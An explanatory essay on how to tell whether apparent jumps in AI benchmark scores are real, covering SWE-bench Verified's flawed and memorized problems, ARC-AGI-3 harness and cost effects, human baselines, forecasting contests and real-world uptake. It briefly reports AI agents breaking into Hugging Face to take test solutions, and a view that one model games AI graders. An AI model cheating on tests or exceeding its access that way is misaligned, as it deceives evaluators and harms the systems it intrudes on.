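SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects, was long a standard test of AI programming. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its solution satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI built this version in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

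The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for.

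That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole test. If all 82 were impossible, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, so even a far better model could have beaten the record by less than three points.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one included a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score had risen in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't show how much of the rise came from memory. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three leading models on every problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's ID alone.

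Because flawed problems hide real progress and memorized answers inflate scores, by February neither a jump nor a plateau on SWE-bench Verified was good evidence about programming skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer memorized answers, but still some.

A model can also obtain answers during the test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July took test solutions so they could cheat, according to CSIS. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its answers as well as what it might have memorized.

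### The model or the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 abstract puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March. The Decoder reported that the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

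The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories. Both features are general and contain no hints about the games.

Settings can make a big difference to a benchmark score even when the model stays the same. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings turned on. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move.

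When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many people compared its score of 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra had the adapted harness and Sol had the standard one. TNW admits making this mistake in its own coverage. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a gain of 55 points over Sol in eight weeks.

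A harness can fail this check completely if its designers build their knowledge of the answers into it. The Decoder describes a handmade harness that scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The scoring rule could also exaggerate a jump. It divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions to finish a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. This resembles the all-or-nothing metrics that make smooth progress look sudden. But the squaring probably explains little of the rise, because ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

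ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra's performance "a meaningful step change," according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Earlier models' scores suggest that the change began before Astra. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so it missed about 232 points for each one it earned. That ratio fell to about 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Each step cut it about twentyfold, so the two steps are about the same size on a logistic scale like the one behind the ECI. The first step took about three months and the second about two.

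By this measure, the unusual progress began with GPT-5.6 Sol, although its score still looked poor. The blogger Alberto noticed the progress in July, writing in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued.

### The same budget

A model may score higher when it is run on a larger budget, without being more capable. In mid-2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost $26,098.

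Spending more did not reliably help GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside it, gives a better comparison. Sol scored 54.9% on the standard setup for about $5,500, well within the old limit. The size of the rise from March's best score of 0.37% to November's depends on what is held fixed.

| What stays fixed | November score | Points gained since March | Share of the headline rise |
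|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 99.6 | 100% |
| The standard harness | 70.3% | 69.9 | 70% |
| The standard harness and a cost below $10,000 | 54.9% | 54.5 | 55% |

More than half of the headline rise therefore remains after both checks. ARC Prize changed the standard setup slightly after March. A new scoring baseline raised scores by about half a point. ARC Prize also reworded the prompt to encourage models to carry notes forward, as its thread on Opus 4.8 mentions. That model scored only 1.5%, so the changes can't account for a gain of more than 50 points.

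More computation can also change what a model seems to be good at. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models' scores on a science test with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. When GPT-5.4 ran at a higher effort setting, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score predicted. That is about as large as the typical difference between a model and the overall trend (8.2 points), so someone unaware of the setting might think the developer had trained a different kind of model.

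When companies compare their models with competitors', the results often reflect more than the difference between the models. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum effort setting and Astra at "xhigh." Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because a fallback model was used on the other nine. Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest to close the gap, so Astra's lead is probably sound. The cost comparison, however, would look different if Fable had run at a lower setting.

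### A fair human comparison

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but it included only games that at least two people had beaten in testing. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, usually about ten per game, and removed or revised any game that proved too hard. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show that a typical person would get a perfect score.

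ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games show that testers fully solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% under the official rules, which give partial credit for unfinished games. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to an average person in July, when it scored 38.3% with the better harness.

The conditions for the human players also matter. They had one attempt at each game and played about nine in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each. ARC Prize paid them more than $100 to attend but only $5 for each game they solved, so they had a modest incentive to keep trying. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's performance on each level as the baseline, but one lucky choice could make that too high, so it switched to the median among players who completed the level.

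GPT-6 Astra beat the new baseline on 96% of levels and needed about 52% fewer actions on average. It therefore played more efficiently than typical successful first-time players from the general public. ARC Prize did not choose people for their skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't show that Astra surpassed human experts. To show that, testers would need to recruit specialists, pay them mainly for results, give them as much time as the work normally takes, and report the best scores as well as the median.

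People and models should also have similar tools. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own maze solver and planning software, while the human testers didn't have a scratch pad. ARC Prize says its human results can't serve as a baseline for that setup.

### Tests nobody could have trained for

The safest way to keep answers out of a model's training data is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) does this with FutureEval, which covers fields such as science, health and geopolitics. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives the average score of a team of leading AI forecasting systems, or bots, against a team of professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

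| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

By the spring of 2026, the bots had almost caught up with the professionals. The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935): if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, so the tie came earlier than that projection suggested.

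This is strong evidence that the improvement is not confined to tests whose answers are online. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because Wilson's series has no score between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The bots may have improved suddenly or steadily during that time. A season of easy questions would also narrow the gap between any two teams.

Some of the gain may also come from harnesses. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the best systems come from startups and hobbyists, some of whom combine models from several companies or buy data that ordinary chatbots can't read. The ten best bots tied with the professionals in the summer, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Metaculus also runs leading models with one standard prompt, which better isolates improvement in the models themselves.

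Results can also depend on the kind of contest. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to hundreds of people and bots. But in FutureEval's individual rankings that summer, professionals took the top four places. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls tournament results like the Cup's "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

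Forecasting covers many subjects, so it is a good check on a claim that models have improved in general. Like the ECI, though, it can miss a jump in one field. An independent test of a claim about hacking would have to be a new hacking problem.

### Work that people accept

An AI-written fix can pass every automated test and still be rejected by a project's maintainer, for example because it is hard to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code by whether the maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in November.

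Results on FrontierCode also suggest that the largest model isn't always much more useful. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) gave the two models roughly equal scores on the ECI, but many users did not find them equally good to work with. Every, a media and software company, has a 30-person team that tries new models on its own coding, writing and design work. The team reported that nobody who tried GPT-6.2 Astra switched to it. They found the model's writing worse than before and said it stopped too early on large coding projects. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, says most feedback was negative. He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may differ from what the user wanted.

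People with hard technical problems were much happier. One said Astra had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. A real jump in mathematics would fit both sets of reactions, because few office jobs depend on it. User reviews are also unreliable, since people may dislike a model's style or prefer a model they already know how to use. They are better evidence of a model's usefulness in a particular job than of the limits of its ability.

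Benchmarks tend to leave out the parts of a job that cause these complaints. METR rated its tasks for "messiness," which includes unclear goals and missing context, on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, which discusses METR's first set of tasks, says the longer software tasks averaged 3.2 and none was above 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. If scores jump on tidy tasks and people still reject the work, the model has probably improved at the part that is easy to specify.

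### Changes outside the test

The slowest check is whether anything changes in the world. A study that Ars Technica covered in October found that AI coding agents helped people write more code but not finish more software, because the extra code had to wait for human review (article summarized in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026). Counting lines of code would therefore have greatly overstated the gain in finished software.

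The models may still have improved, since a bottleneck elsewhere can hide the effect of a better model. More spending can also raise the number of software flaws people find even if models stay the same, so a higher count doesn't prove that the models improved.

Prediction markets are an attractive real-world test because wrong forecasts lose money, but traders can also profit by luck. One AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. That was the sixth-best return in the history of Kalshi, a popular prediction market, and among so many traders a few will do extremely well by luck. The startup FutureSearch made a respectable 6% on $100,000 between June and September, but three months is too short to rule out luck.

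CSIS recommends deciding before a test which harmful outcome it concerns, who might cause it, what that person already has, and which obstacle the model would remove. This helps in interpreting biology results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That would be a large change if the obstacle were writing the protocol, but if it were laboratory work, the relevant evidence would be the trial in which models did not significantly help novices complete it.

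### What the four views predict for the next jump

These checks can also help test the four main views in the debate, two about consequences and two about apparent jumps. A dash in the table means that a view makes no prediction.

| Observation after an apparent jump | One skill is enough | Several are necessary | Measurement | Real thresholds | Do the views differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precursors:** weaker models made partial progress | – | – | Expected | Possible | No |
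| **Precursors:** nobody finds earlier progress on any measure | – | – | Unlikely | Possible | **Yes** |
| **Breadth:** scores jump in only one field | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| **Breadth:** scores jump together on many tests with different scoring rules | – | – | Unlikely | Possible | **Yes** |
| **Continuous metrics:** progress looks smooth | – | – | Expected | Possible | No |
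| **Continuous metrics:** the jump remains | – | – | Unlikely | Possible | **Yes** |
| **Uplift:** people suddenly complete whole jobs far more often | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Expected | **Yes** |
| **Uplift:** actors who lacked only this skill still face other obstacles to existential-scale harm | Unlikely | Expected | – | – | **Yes** |
| **Real-world effects:** familiar kinds of incident become more common | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
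| **Real-world effects:** a model uses one great skill to gain money, helpers and new skills | Expected in some fields | Unlikely | – | – | **Yes** |

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 does little to show whether the measurement view or the threshold view is right. Weaker models had made partial progress, and the last two big steps were equal on a logistic scale, which fits either view. Other companies' models also caught up quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, apparently using each model's best setup. A better test would be to give several consecutive models to people with real work to do and see whether the share of finished jobs jumps when the scores do.

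Evidence on whether one superhuman skill is enough for existential-scale harm, or whether several capabilities are necessary, is harder to get. No benchmark score distinguishes the two views, and nobody can safely test a complete route to such harm. Researchers can still take a proposed route, assume that a model supplies one superhuman skill, and ask specialists in the other steps what would remain to be done. Repeatedly finding obstacles that the skill doesn't remove would favor the view that several capabilities are necessary, though even one route without such obstacles would support the view that one skill is enough.
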